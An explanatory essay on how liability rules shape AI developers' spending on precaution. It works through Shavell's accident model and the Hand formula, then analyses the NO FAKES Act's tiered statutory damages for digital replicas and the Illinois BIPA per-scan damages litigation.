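# How the design of damages affects AI developers' investment in precaution

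## How damages change what a firm spends on preventing harm

Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay. In the United States, most claims for damages between strangers come under tort law, a largely judge-made body of rules on when one party must pay for harm to another. AI developers have no general exemption from it. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a developer whose system injures people or damages property may owe damages if the developer was careless in building, storing or releasing it. When they wrote, courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models, so it was unclear how judges would apply tort law to them.

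A firm that expects to pay damages for harm has a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the justification for liability must lie in large part in this deterrence, because ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply. He points to estimates that legal and other costs of the liability system come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

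Precaution here includes testing an AI system for longer, building safeguards into it, and giving up revenue by delaying its release. How much a developer spends on precaution depends on the size of the damages, how courts calculate them, and how likely the developer is to actually pay them. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the eighteenth century about sanctions as a way to discourage bad conduct, but the modern economic theory of accidents dates from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work in the 1960s, and the first formal proofs of its main results date from 1973.

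### The accident model

The model has three ingredients. A firm spends an amount x on precaution. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident happens, it does harm h. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected harm, p(x)h, which is what the accidents would cost on average if the firm ran the same risk many times over. In the version that Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out, society wants the lowest possible sum of the two costs:

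x + p(x)h

The sum of precaution spending and expected harm is lowest where one more dollar of precaution would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. Until that point, an extra dollar is worth spending because it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and after that it prevents less. The best amount of precaution therefore usually leaves some risk.

The firm instead minimises x plus its expected liability, which is the damages it would pay multiplied by the chance that it has to pay them. Shavell assumes for simplicity that firms are risk-neutral, so they treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain bill of $10,000. Whether the firm spends the right amount on precaution then depends on whether its expected liability matches the expected harm.

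In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a system that could cause an accident doing $1bn of harm. The developer can choose among four levels of precaution.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $40m | $40m |
| Basic | $10m | 2% | $20m | $30m |
| Extended | $18m | 1% | $10m | $28m |
| Exhaustive | $30m | 0.8% | $8m | $38m |

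Basic precaution costs $10m and removes $20m of expected harm. Extended precaution costs another $8m and removes another $10m. Exhaustive precaution costs $12m more and removes only another $2m, so the extra spending is wasteful even though it would make the system safer. Extended precaution is best because it has the lowest total of precaution costs and remaining expected harm, at $28m.

If the developer owes nothing for accidents, it spends nothing on precaution, and other people bear $40m of expected harm. If it always pays for the full harm, it bears the costs in the last column of the table and chooses extended precaution without being told to.

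Suppose the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes, either because it could not afford the full sum (lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof) or because some victims never sue. Extended precaution saves the developer money compared with basic precaution only if it expects to pay more than 80 cents per dollar of harm. Between 50 and 80 cents it chooses basic precaution, and below 50 cents it takes none. Damages would have to exceed six times the harm before the developer moved up to exhaustive precaution. These thresholds come from invented numbers and would differ for a real firm, but they show that spending can fall in steps, and that a modest shortfall in expected liability can be enough to lose a whole level of precaution.

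### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

The analysis so far has been based on strict liability, under which a developer pays for accidents whatever it did to avoid them. Under negligence, which Shavell describes as the dominant rule in practice, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

Suppose a court treats extended precaution as reasonable care. A developer that takes no precaution still faces total costs of $40m, and one that stops at basic precaution still faces $30m, because both would lose in court. One that takes extended precaution pays $18m for it and nothing more. The developer again chooses extended precaution, and has a stronger reason to than before, because spending the last $8m frees it from liability.

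The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have had someone on board. He wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The burden here included confining the attendant to the barge as well as paying his wages, but Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.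 The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

The Hand formula gives the right answer only if a court applies it step by step. A developer that stops at basic precaution is negligent, because the next step costs $8m and would prevent $10m of expected harm. A developer that stops at extended precaution is not negligent, because the next step costs $12m and would prevent only $2m. But a court that compared exhaustive precaution with no precaution would find that it costs $30m and prevents $32m of expected harm, and would wrongly require it. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one in modern economics. Shavell claims only that judges' rough weighing of risk against burden produces results as if they were trying to minimise total costs, not that they do this arithmetic.

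That weighing requires a lot of information. Under strict liability a court has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also find out what the firm did, what else it could have done, and what difference that would have made. If the court in the example believes that basic precaution is enough, the developer spends only $10m. If the court insists on exhaustive precaution, the developer does better to stay at extended precaution and pay for its accidents, because that costs $28m rather than $30m. Where courts are unpredictable, firms may also overspend on precaution to reduce the risk of being found negligent.

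A negligence rule also fails to encourage precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A driver who is strictly liable has a reason to look often enough, while a driver under a negligence rule has none, because no court will know how often they looked. The same goes for research and development, which a court would find hard to write into a standard of care. Much of what makes an AI system safe or unsafe is similarly hard for a court to assess. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that AI's complexity can obscure the facts so thoroughly that a victim fails to prove negligence even where the developer probably made a mistake.

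### How much of an activity a firm undertakes

The rules also differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity a firm does. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to work out this difference in full. A firm decides how much of an activity to do as well as how carefully to do it, and more of a risky activity means more accidents even when the firm takes reasonable care every time.

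Suppose the four levels of precaution in the table apply to every system the developer releases, and one more release would earn it $25m before the cost of precaution. Under negligence, the developer spends $18m on extended precaution, owes nothing for accidents and makes $7m, so it goes ahead. But the release also causes $10m of expected harm to strangers, which leaves society $3m worse off overall. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay that $10m itself, so it would not go ahead. Shavell illustrates this with taxis. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for accidents, so fares are too low, passengers take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt than if fares included the cost of the harm.

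How much this matters depends on the harm that remains after reasonable care. Mowing a lawn leaves little such harm, but blasting with explosives leaves much more, and advanced AI systems are like blasting if they remain dangerous after reasonable testing. The calculation above also treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit of the release. If users and the wider public gain more than the developer can charge for, strict liability will also stop some releases that were worth making.

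Under strict liability, victims who know they will recover every loss have less reason to protect themselves. Courts partly address this by denying damages to careless victims, but this doesn't limit how much victims expose themselves to the risk. The problem is minor where victims could have done almost nothing to protect themselves, as when an aircraft falls on a house.

American courts apply strict liability to activities they call abnormally dangerous. In the examples from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a person injured by flying rubble from dynamite or by a neighbour's pet tiger can expect payment even if the owner took reasonable precautions. Courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell accepts the danger requirement but rejects the other, because it exempts every common activity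 however much harm it does. Frontier AI development might meet both requirements, because few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. But Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts will hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and courts usually refuse to apply the doctrine to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands. Products liability makes sellers answer for injuries from defective products, but it mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and courts have so far most often held that software on its own is not a product. Negligence is therefore the likely default for AI developers.

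### Compensatory, statutory and punitive damages

So far, damages have equalled the harm. Lawyers call these compensatory damages, because the victim proves a loss and the injurer pays that amount. Under strict liability, they produce the right level of precaution, provided that the injurer always pays them. But the size of a loss can be hard to prove. A court can look up the price of a wrecked car, while a lost family photograph album has no market price, and courts are likely to misjudge such losses. The harm to a person whose face appears in a fabricated video is hard to value for much the same reason.

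With statutory damages, a legislature fixes a sum for each violation, and the victim collects it without proving the size of the loss. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives a reason to think this need not weaken deterrence. Drivers do not know whom they might hit or what that person earns, so they respond to the average harm. A court that took its figures from a table would therefore leave their incentives about where they were, and would save much of the money that both sides now spend arguing over the amount. The argument is weaker when the injurer knows in advance that the harm will be unusually large, or when precaution makes accidents less severe as well as less frequent, because a flat sum does not vary with the severity of the harm. A fixed sum can also make small claims worth bringing. Without one, nobody sues when the provable loss is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit,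 and a firm can ignore the harm even where preventing it would cost almost nothing.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish or deter conduct that falls far short of what is acceptable. In the accident model, they are usually a mistake. If damages in the example are doubled, the developer still chooses extended precaution, but its expected liability rises from $10m to $20m. Under strict liability, it would then abandon any release earning between $28m and $38m, even though all such releases were worth making. The main exception is when an injurer often escapes paying for harm it causes, because multiplying damages can then restore the missing incentive.

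### When safety regulation does better

Liability applies after harm occurs, whereas safety regulation, the main alternative, sets requirements for firms beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two on four criteria.

The first factor is who knows the risk. A regulator that cannot tell safer firms from more dangerous ones has to set one standard for all, so the safer firms spend too much on precaution and the more dangerous ones too little. Liable firms adjust their precautions to their own circumstances. This favours liability for AI, since developers know far more about their systems than officials do. But a liable firm bases its precautions on the risk it believes it faces. If the developer in the example thought every accident probability was a tenth of its true value, it would expect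 to pay only $4m with no precaution and would take none, even under strict liability and fully intending to pay. Such errors are easy to make about accidents that have never happened before.

The effect of damages also depends on the injurer's ability to pay. A firm cannot lose more than it has, whereas a safety requirement applies whatever its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that inability to pay is a problem with large firms as well as individuals.

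A firm may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace, or so widely spread that no single victim has enough reason to go to court. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

The last test is the cost of running each system. Courts are needed only when harm occurs, which in the example is once in a hundred releases if the firm takes extended precaution. A regulator also has to check firms that will never have an accident. But lawsuits are expensive, and millions of them over one continuing harm may cost more than regulation would.

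Shavell concludes that existing practice roughly makes sense in relying on liability for ordinary accidents and on heavy regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. Using a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows that using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower minimum level of precaution than it would need without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If firms are likely enough to escape suit, or have few enough assets, liability adds no precaution beyond the minimum, and prevention depends on regulation alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar view of frontier AI. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose, but would keep tort law as a stopgap before regulation and a supplement afterwards.

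Damages are poorly suited to preventing rare and very large AI accidents, because developers cannot easily learn how likely these accidents are, may be unable to pay for the harm, and might also escape suit. The misuse of people's faces, voices and creative work is a useful comparison because damages are better suited to it. It happens often, so developers can learn how likely it is and courts see enough cases to show how firms respond to damages. It usually has an identifiable victim, who can recognise the face or voice and has a reason to sue. Legislatures have also set damages for some of this misuse. Illinois does so for the unlawful collection of biometric data such as face scans, and federal copyright law does so for copied works. Most developers can afford to pay a single claim, but they may not be able to pay the total once a court multiplies the sum by the number of violations.

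## The NO FAKES Act: a price list that charges less to firms that take care

The NO FAKES Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give every person a federal right to control digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated likenesses of their voice or appearance. Someone who found an unauthorised replica of themselves online could sue whoever made it public, without having to prove a loss, because the bill sets the damages for each violation. An online service would owe less per violation if it had tried harder to follow the bill's rules, which gives it a financial reason to take precautions.

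The bill is not law. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's briefing, counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, although three Republican members raised free-speech concerns and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to the obligations on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The matching House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to Congress Docket's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Lawmakers were still debating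 the measure in late November, when the head of the talent agency CAA urged them to pass it (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What each violation costs

The version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) that the committee sent to the full Senate covers two kinds of conduct: making an unauthorised replica public, and offering a product or service for replicating particular people without their permission (a "covered product" below). The bill sets the following fixed sums.

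| Who is liable | For a replica | For a covered product |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
| Any other entity | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

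A work here is a single video, image or recording that contains the replica. The fixed sum is a minimum, so a victim who proves a larger loss collects that instead, along with any profit the violator made from the replica. A court may add punitive damages, with no stated limit, if the violation was wilful and the victim proves that the violator acted with malice or fraud, knew it was breaking the law, or deliberately avoided finding out.

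Suppose an upload site is liable for 200 fake videos, each viewed 1,000 times. If the site made a good-faith effort to comply, it owes $25,000 per video, or $5m in total. If it did not, it owes $5,000 per viewing. That would come to $5m per video, or $1bn in total, but the cap limits it to $750,000 per video, or $150m in total.

A video reaches the cap at its 150th copy or display. After that, the fixed sum stays the same even if ten million people see it, and only the actual losses and profits that the victim can claim still depend on the size of the audience. When the audience is very small, a site that made an effort would owe more than one that made none. For a video that three people had watched, it would owe $25,000 instead of $15,000. This is unlikely to matter much, since few videos with so small an audience will lead to a lawsuit.

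A good-faith effort saves the site the full $145m only if every victim sues and wins, and most probably won't. If one violation in twenty leads to payment, the site's expected liability is $250,000 with a good-faith effort and $7.5m without one, so it still gains by spending anything up to $7.25m on compliance. Under a single rate of $25,000, a programme that prevented all 200 violations would save the site only $250,000. The gap between the tiers therefore encourages precaution far more than the lower rate alone would.

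A service that complies in full owes nothing. The $25,000 rate applies to a service that tried to comply but fell short, for instance by removing a video too slowly or missing a second copy. That rate is one-thirtieth of the maximum, whereas under ordinary negligence a firm that falls slightly short of reasonable care pays for the whole harm.

### Precautions on the list and off it

An upload site owes nothing for a replica until it receives a valid notice or court order about that replica, unless it deliberately avoided receiving one. Its duties after receiving one depend on what kind of service it is. The U.S. Senate bill gives each kind a slightly different safe harbour, a rule that frees a firm from liability if it takes specified steps.

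| Precaution | Sites that mostly host users' uploads | Music services with user uploads | Other registered services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register an agent to receive notices | Required | Required | Optional, but needed for the safe harbour |
| Remove the replica after a valid notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the complainant and the uploader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove matching copies uploaded later | Yes | Yes, for music recordings | No |
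| Have a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts | No | No | Yes, except search engines |

Registering an agent is the cheapest step and has the clearest effect. If a service must register but doesn't do so within 90 days, a court would presume in any lawsuit that it made no good-faith effort. That would put the service in the $750,000 tier unless it could show otherwise.

Services match files using what the bill calls a digital fingerprint, an identifier so specific to one file that a false match is practically impossible. Each service chooses its technique, and the bill permits a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes completely if anyone crops the picture or re-encodes the sound, so a service could meet the requirement with a tool that catches only exact copies. The duty also covers only copies that users upload after the service has processed the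 notice, so a victim has to report each earlier copy separately.

The account-closing rule has a strange gap. Sites that mostly host users' uploads, where one would expect to find persistent offenders, can keep those offenders' accounts open and owe nothing, as long as they remove each fake after a notice and block its copies.

Several other precautions do not reduce the damages a service owes. The bill imposes no general duty to monitor, so a site that looks for replicas before anyone complains is in the same position as one that waits. Labelling a replica as AI-generated is no defence. Using a voluntary removal tool does not by itself count as knowing about a particular violation, which removes one reason not to look for replicas. But if a site is liable only after a notice, finding a replica first saves it only the cost of handling the complaint.

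### What changes for AI developers

Most companies that make AI models would owe nothing under the U.S. Senate bill for what their users produce. If a user published a fake video made with a general-purpose generator, the user would be liable, but the company that makes the generator would not be, either directly or for having helped. The company would lose this protection only if its generator were a covered product, meaning one that is primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by the company for making such replicas.

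An app that promises songs in a named star's voice would clearly qualify. A tool that copies any voice from a short sample is harder to classify, because its maker has no particular person in mind, even if most users do.

Liability under the bill depends on what a product is for, so the developer of a general-purpose model has an expected liability of zero however much precaution it takes. It does not reduce its liability by refusing prompts that name real people, checking that speakers have agreed to the copying of their voices, or testing how easily users can bypass its filters. A company whose advertisements promise imitations of particular singers could escape the marketing test by changing the advertisements without changing the model.

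The argument for this protection is reasonable. A general generator has many lawful uses, and its developer cannot know what a user will later do with a file, whereas the user knows who is in the video and whether they agreed. But the developer is often the only party that can prevent the replica from being made, and the bill gives it no financial reason to try.

A developer that publishes material itself, for example in a public gallery of its users' creations, may be liable for replicas there. Unless the gallery makes the company an upload site, it can choose whether to register as an online service. Registering gives it the safe harbour and the right to wait for a formal notice, but also exposes it to the $750,000 tier. An unregistered company is liable only if it knows about a replica or deliberately avoids knowing. It owes nothing if it removes the replica as soon as it can after finding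 out, and a fixed $25,000 per work if it doesn't. A company that expects to ignore complaints would therefore do better not to register.

A distributor of a covered product can also owe far more than its maker. A website whose main function is to offer such a product does not count as an online service, so a company that builds and sells a tool for cloning celebrities falls into the last row of the table and owes a fixed $25,000. A registered app store that carries the tool and makes no effort to comply owes $750,000, thirty times as much. The bill does not settle whether the maker of a tool that clones 100 singers owes the sum once or to each singer.

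The fixed sum hardly matters for a successful product. If the tool made $2m from copying singers, they could claim the $2m, and a court could also order the company to stop. The Act is weakest against a tool that its maker gives away, because there are no profits to claim. If the victims cannot prove their losses either, a company could release a cloning tool for little more than $25,000 and legal fees, unless a court added punitive damages.

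State law fills part of the gap. The bill would preserve state claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against those who distribute products capable of producing replicas. It would also preserve state statutes on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, regardless of when they were enacted. But it would override most newer state claims over replicas in expressive works such as films and songs.

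### Why fix the sums in advance

The main argument for fixed sums is that these losses are hard to prove. An actor might show what an advertiser would have paid to use their face, but a teacher whose face appears in a fake advertisement has probably lost no income, so a court would have to guess what the humiliation was worth. By Shavell's argument about tables of damages, a standard figure need not weaken deterrence if it is close to the average harm.

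Fixed sums also make small claims worth bringing, and other parts of the U.S. Senate bill further raise the chance that a violator pays. A plaintiff who wins recovers reasonable legal fees, while a defendant who wins recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. Victims can also have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering an online service to identify an anonymous uploader.

Services can also work out in advance what a failure would cost them, which may help explain the bill's broad support. According to S&P Global (2026), Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms back it. The technology firms also have an interest in the safe harbours and the protection for general generators.

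Critics can object that the amounts are arbitrary. A violator owes at least $5,000 or $25,000 even if only ten people saw the fake and none believed it. And because victims can choose actual losses and profits when those are higher, the average payment will exceed the average harm. Suppose half of all replicas do $1,000 of harm and half do $49,000, for an average of $25,000. A flat payment of $25,000 would match that average, but under the bill, victims of the smaller harms would collect $25,000 and victims of the larger ones $49,000, for an average of $37,000.

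That excess could be useful, since many victims never sue. In this example, expected liability equals expected harm if about two-thirds of victims collect. Firms still pay too little if fewer collect, and too much if more do. The bill provides no way to determine which is the case.

### Lawful speech and false notices

The more serious objection is that services will remove lawful material. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. According to Raw Story, Cruz asked in the Senate whether the bill might cover satire from sites such as *The Onion*, or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it would not threaten free speech at all.

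The financial incentives favor removal, as the critics argue. Suppose a service receives a complaint about a realistic AI parody of a senator and is 95% sure that the video is lawful. If it leaves the video up, it has a 5% chance of owing at least $25,000, an expected cost of at least $1,250 before legal fees. Taking the video down might lose it a few dollars of advertising, so a service that cares only about money will take it down.

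The U.S. Senate bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, except where the replica is sexually explicit. A registered service that reasonably but wrongly believes something is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. As worded, this second protection does not cover a reasonable mistake about whether an exemption applies. A realistic AI parody of a senator, for example, is still a digital replica, and it is lawful because of the parody exemption.

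The bill also penalises false notices. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim that a replica is unauthorised or outside the exemptions owes $25,000 per notice, or the victim's losses and legal costs if those are greater. A complainant who never considered the exemptions in good faith counts as having made a false claim knowingly. If a record label sent 10,000 automated notices without considering them, and 1% of the notices targeted lawful parodies, it could owe $2.5m.

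The penalty makes people more careful about complaining, but it does not change what the service does once a complaint arrives. The service owes nothing for removing too much. It can also refuse to restore a video after the uploader objects, and if it does restore the video, it must wait at least 14 days, which is a long time for topical satire. Objecting is also harder than complaining. The complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader must sign in person before a notary, provide contact details that go to the complainant, and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. These requirements may well deter an anonymous satirist from objecting.

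### Whether a checklist buys safety

The checklist avoids several problems with negligence. A court can check whether the service had an agent, when the notice arrived and when the video came down, without having to estimate the probability of harm or imagine what else the service could have done. Services know the standard in advance, and victims can establish most of the facts without much expense.

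Removal prevents more harm when the harm builds slowly. It works well for a fake song that gains listeners over several months, but much less well for a fake video released the night before an election or a fake investment advertisement that empties someone's savings in an afternoon. A cloned voice in a single private phone call probably falls outside the U.S. Senate bill, because it covers replicas that reach the public.

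The standard for removal adapts a little as technology improves. Services must act as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible", so a delay excusable today may not be in five years. But the test is what is feasible for the particular provider. A service with few moderators and poor software could argue that it removed material as fast as it could, even though it had earlier chosen not to hire more moderators.

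The larger weakness is that the bill stops rewarding precaution once a service has done everything on the list. Suppose a fully compliant site receives valid notices about 10,000 fakes a year, and could halve that number with a detection system costing $4m. Under the bill, the system would save the site nothing in damages, because it already owes nothing. If compliant services instead owed $1,000 for each fake that a victim had to report, the system would save the site $5m, more than it costs. The bill therefore gives services a financial reason to respond properly to complaints, but not to reduce their number. However, a charge like this would also give the site another reason to block lawful parodies.

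## Counting violations: Illinois's biometric law and the Anthropic copyright settlement

The NO FAKES Act caps the fixed damages that a service can owe for each fake video. Without a cap, a modest sum per violation can add up to a very large total, depending on what counts as one violation. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2026, judges and legislators changed how courts count BIPA violations but not the sum owed for each one. As a result, some employers' potential damages rose into the billions and then fell back to millions.

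BIPA took effect in 2008 and covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It also needs consent to pass the data on. If a company takes someone's data without these steps, that person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual loss if that is greater. They do not have to show that the data leaked or was misused.

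### From scans to people

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant in Illinois for the hamburger chain White Castle, which required its employees to scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and computers. An outside company checked each scan. According to Cothron, White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle replied that any violation happened in 2008, at her first scan under BIPA, so she had sued too late. Her case depended on whether the later scans were violations too.

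In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), four of the seven judges on the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan without consent was a separate violation, as was each transmission to the outside company. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17bn to as many as 9,500 current and former workers. Had the court counted one violation per worker, the total would have been $9.5m for negligence. Counting collection and transmission once each per worker would have made the total between $19m and $95m.

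Suppose an employer scans each of its 1,000 workers 500 times without consent, or about twice a day for a working year.

| Unit of counting | Violations | Damages if negligent | Damages if reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scan | 500,000 | $500m | $2.5bn |
| Each worker | 1,000 | $1m | $5m |

If the employer also sent every scan to an outside company without consent, all four totals would double.

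The majority in *Cothron* thought the statute's wording left them no choice, and invited the legislature to reconsider the damages. The legislature did so in *Public Act 103-0769*, which took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same goes for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. An employer that scanned both fingerprints and faces could still owe each worker for both.

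The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits, and most trial judges who considered the question decided it did not, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, took up three such cases as *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* One plaintiff claimed $7.5m for 1,500 fingerprint scans (ArentFox Schiff, *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The ruling depended on whether the amendment was "procedural" or "substantive", and one judge remarked at the hearing that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*, 2026).

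On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously held that the 2024 amendment was procedural. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*, explain that the legislature had changed the section on remedies but not companies' duties, and that Illinois courts generally apply changes in remedies to pending cases. The judges also read the $1,000 and $5,000 figures as maximum awards, not minimums, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). But they were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* points out, so state courts remain free to disagree.

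Cutting damages for past scans cannot change the precautions employers took at the time, but it could affect later precautions if firms come to expect legislators to reduce damages whenever the total gets large enough.

### The value of a consent form

Suppose it costs the employer in the example $20 per worker, or $20,000 in all, to explain the scanning and collect signed releases. If a court finds negligence and counts one violation per worker, the releases are worth their cost if the chance of having to pay damages is above 2%. If it counts one per scan, that threshold falls to 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. Counting scans gives a much stronger incentive in theory, but an employer that takes the law at all seriously would collect the releases in both cases.

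The choice of unit matters more once an employer has already broken the law. Scanning the same workers again adds nothing to the damages if a court counts workers, but adds $2m every working day if it counts scans. This was the majority's best argument in *Cothron*. The majority quoted the Seventh Circuit's earlier warning in the case that firms would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations cost them nothing.

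Justice Overstreet replied in dissent that a court can order a firm to stop, and that an employer would still owe damages to everyone it hired afterwards. The second point is strong for a restaurant chain, where staff change often. If the employer in the example hires 300 people a year, failing to use the forms costs it another $300,000 a year. The point is weaker for a firm with a stable workforce, which might continue the violations for years without paying more. A charge of $1,000 per worker per year would give both kinds of firm a reason to stop, and cost the employer in the example $1m for each year of delay.

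Counting scans is meant to end violations early, but it also gives workers a reason to delay reporting them. Each extra day of scanning would add $2,000 to a worker's claim, and Overstreet argued that the worker loses nothing by letting the scans continue, because the employer already has the fingerprint.

The harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of scans. 500 scans of one finger are surely not 500 times as harmful as one, even if repeated collection might increase the risk that someone mishandles the data, as the Seventh Circuit had suggested. Overstreet compared an employer that checks a fingerprint at every login with a company that deliberately sells the same fingerprint to a stranger. The seller would owe $5,000, while the employer might owe hundreds or thousands of times as much.

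When totals are very large, higher damages for worse conduct can also fail to add any deterrence. If the employer in the example has assets of $50m, damages counted per scan would ruin it whether it was negligent ($500m) or reckless ($2.5bn). If damages were counted per worker, it would owe $1m for negligence or $5m for recklessness. It could pay either sum, so the extra $4m would give it a further reason to avoid recklessness.

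### How companies responded

Most of what is known about companies' responses comes from lawsuits, settlements and public announcements. These sources miss firms that quietly redesigned their systems and firms that ignored the law without being sued, so they show what kinds of response occurred but not how common each was. A stronger test would compare how firms in Illinois and in neighbouring states stored biometric data before and after *Cothron*.

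The cheapest response is a consent form, which White Castle introduced in 2018. Workers learn from it what is happening to their data, but it does not make a stored fingerprint harder to steal. They may also have little choice about signing, because BIPA lets employers make it a condition of the job. The 2024 amendment makes consent forms cheaper still by allowing electronic signatures.

Other companies kept products out of Illinois. In 2018 Google excluded the state from a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises people's faces. Charfoos and colleagues write that some businesses left the state or withheld products from it, and Constangy's *After 16 years, BIPA is amended to limit potential damages for violations* says that BIPA made biometrics too risky to use in many cases. Both sources come from law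 firms that defend companies against BIPA suits, and neither gives examples or numbers.

Withdrawing a product from Illinois removes the risk to people there, but also the product's benefits. In the accident model, a firm that pays for the harm it causes withdraws a product only when the harm outweighs the benefit. This does not hold under BIPA because its damages do not depend on the harm. The makers of a harmless toy and a dangerous surveillance tool can owe the same amount per person, and the toy maker may withdraw first because it has less to gain in Illinois.

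Deleting data is closer to precaution, since deleted data can't be stolen. In 2021 a federal judge approved a $650m BIPA settlement over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, and later that year the company announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion users. It attributed the decision to public concern and unclear regulation, so BIPA was at most one of several causes.

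Many more companies simply paid. Lawyers had filed nearly 2,000 BIPA suits between 2017 and early 2023, according to a Reuters count in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023), and filings in Illinois courts reportedly rose by 65% in the two months after *Cothron*. In the best-known trial, a jury found that the railway BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers, and the judge awarded $5,000 per driver, or $228m in total. The drivers' lawyers argued that there had been 136,800 violations, which would have tripled the award. The judge instead threw out the award because damages under BIPA are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75m in 2024. White Castle settled for about $9.4m, which was roughly $1,000 per worker and less than 0.1% of the $17bn it had warned of.

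More recent payments to employees are similar. Workers who used a biometric time clock can expect about $964 each from a $925,000 settlement (Aljets, *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000*, 2026), and workers who used a finger scanner in another case can expect about $900 (Aljets, *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit*, 2026). People who recorded video interviews for employers through the hiring software company HireVue will get much less, by one estimate about $150 each from a $3.75m fund (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026). Observers expect *Clay* to push settlements lower (Law360, *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*, 2026). But White Castle settled for about $1,000 per worker before *Clay*, so the effect may be smaller than the fall in theoretical damages suggests.

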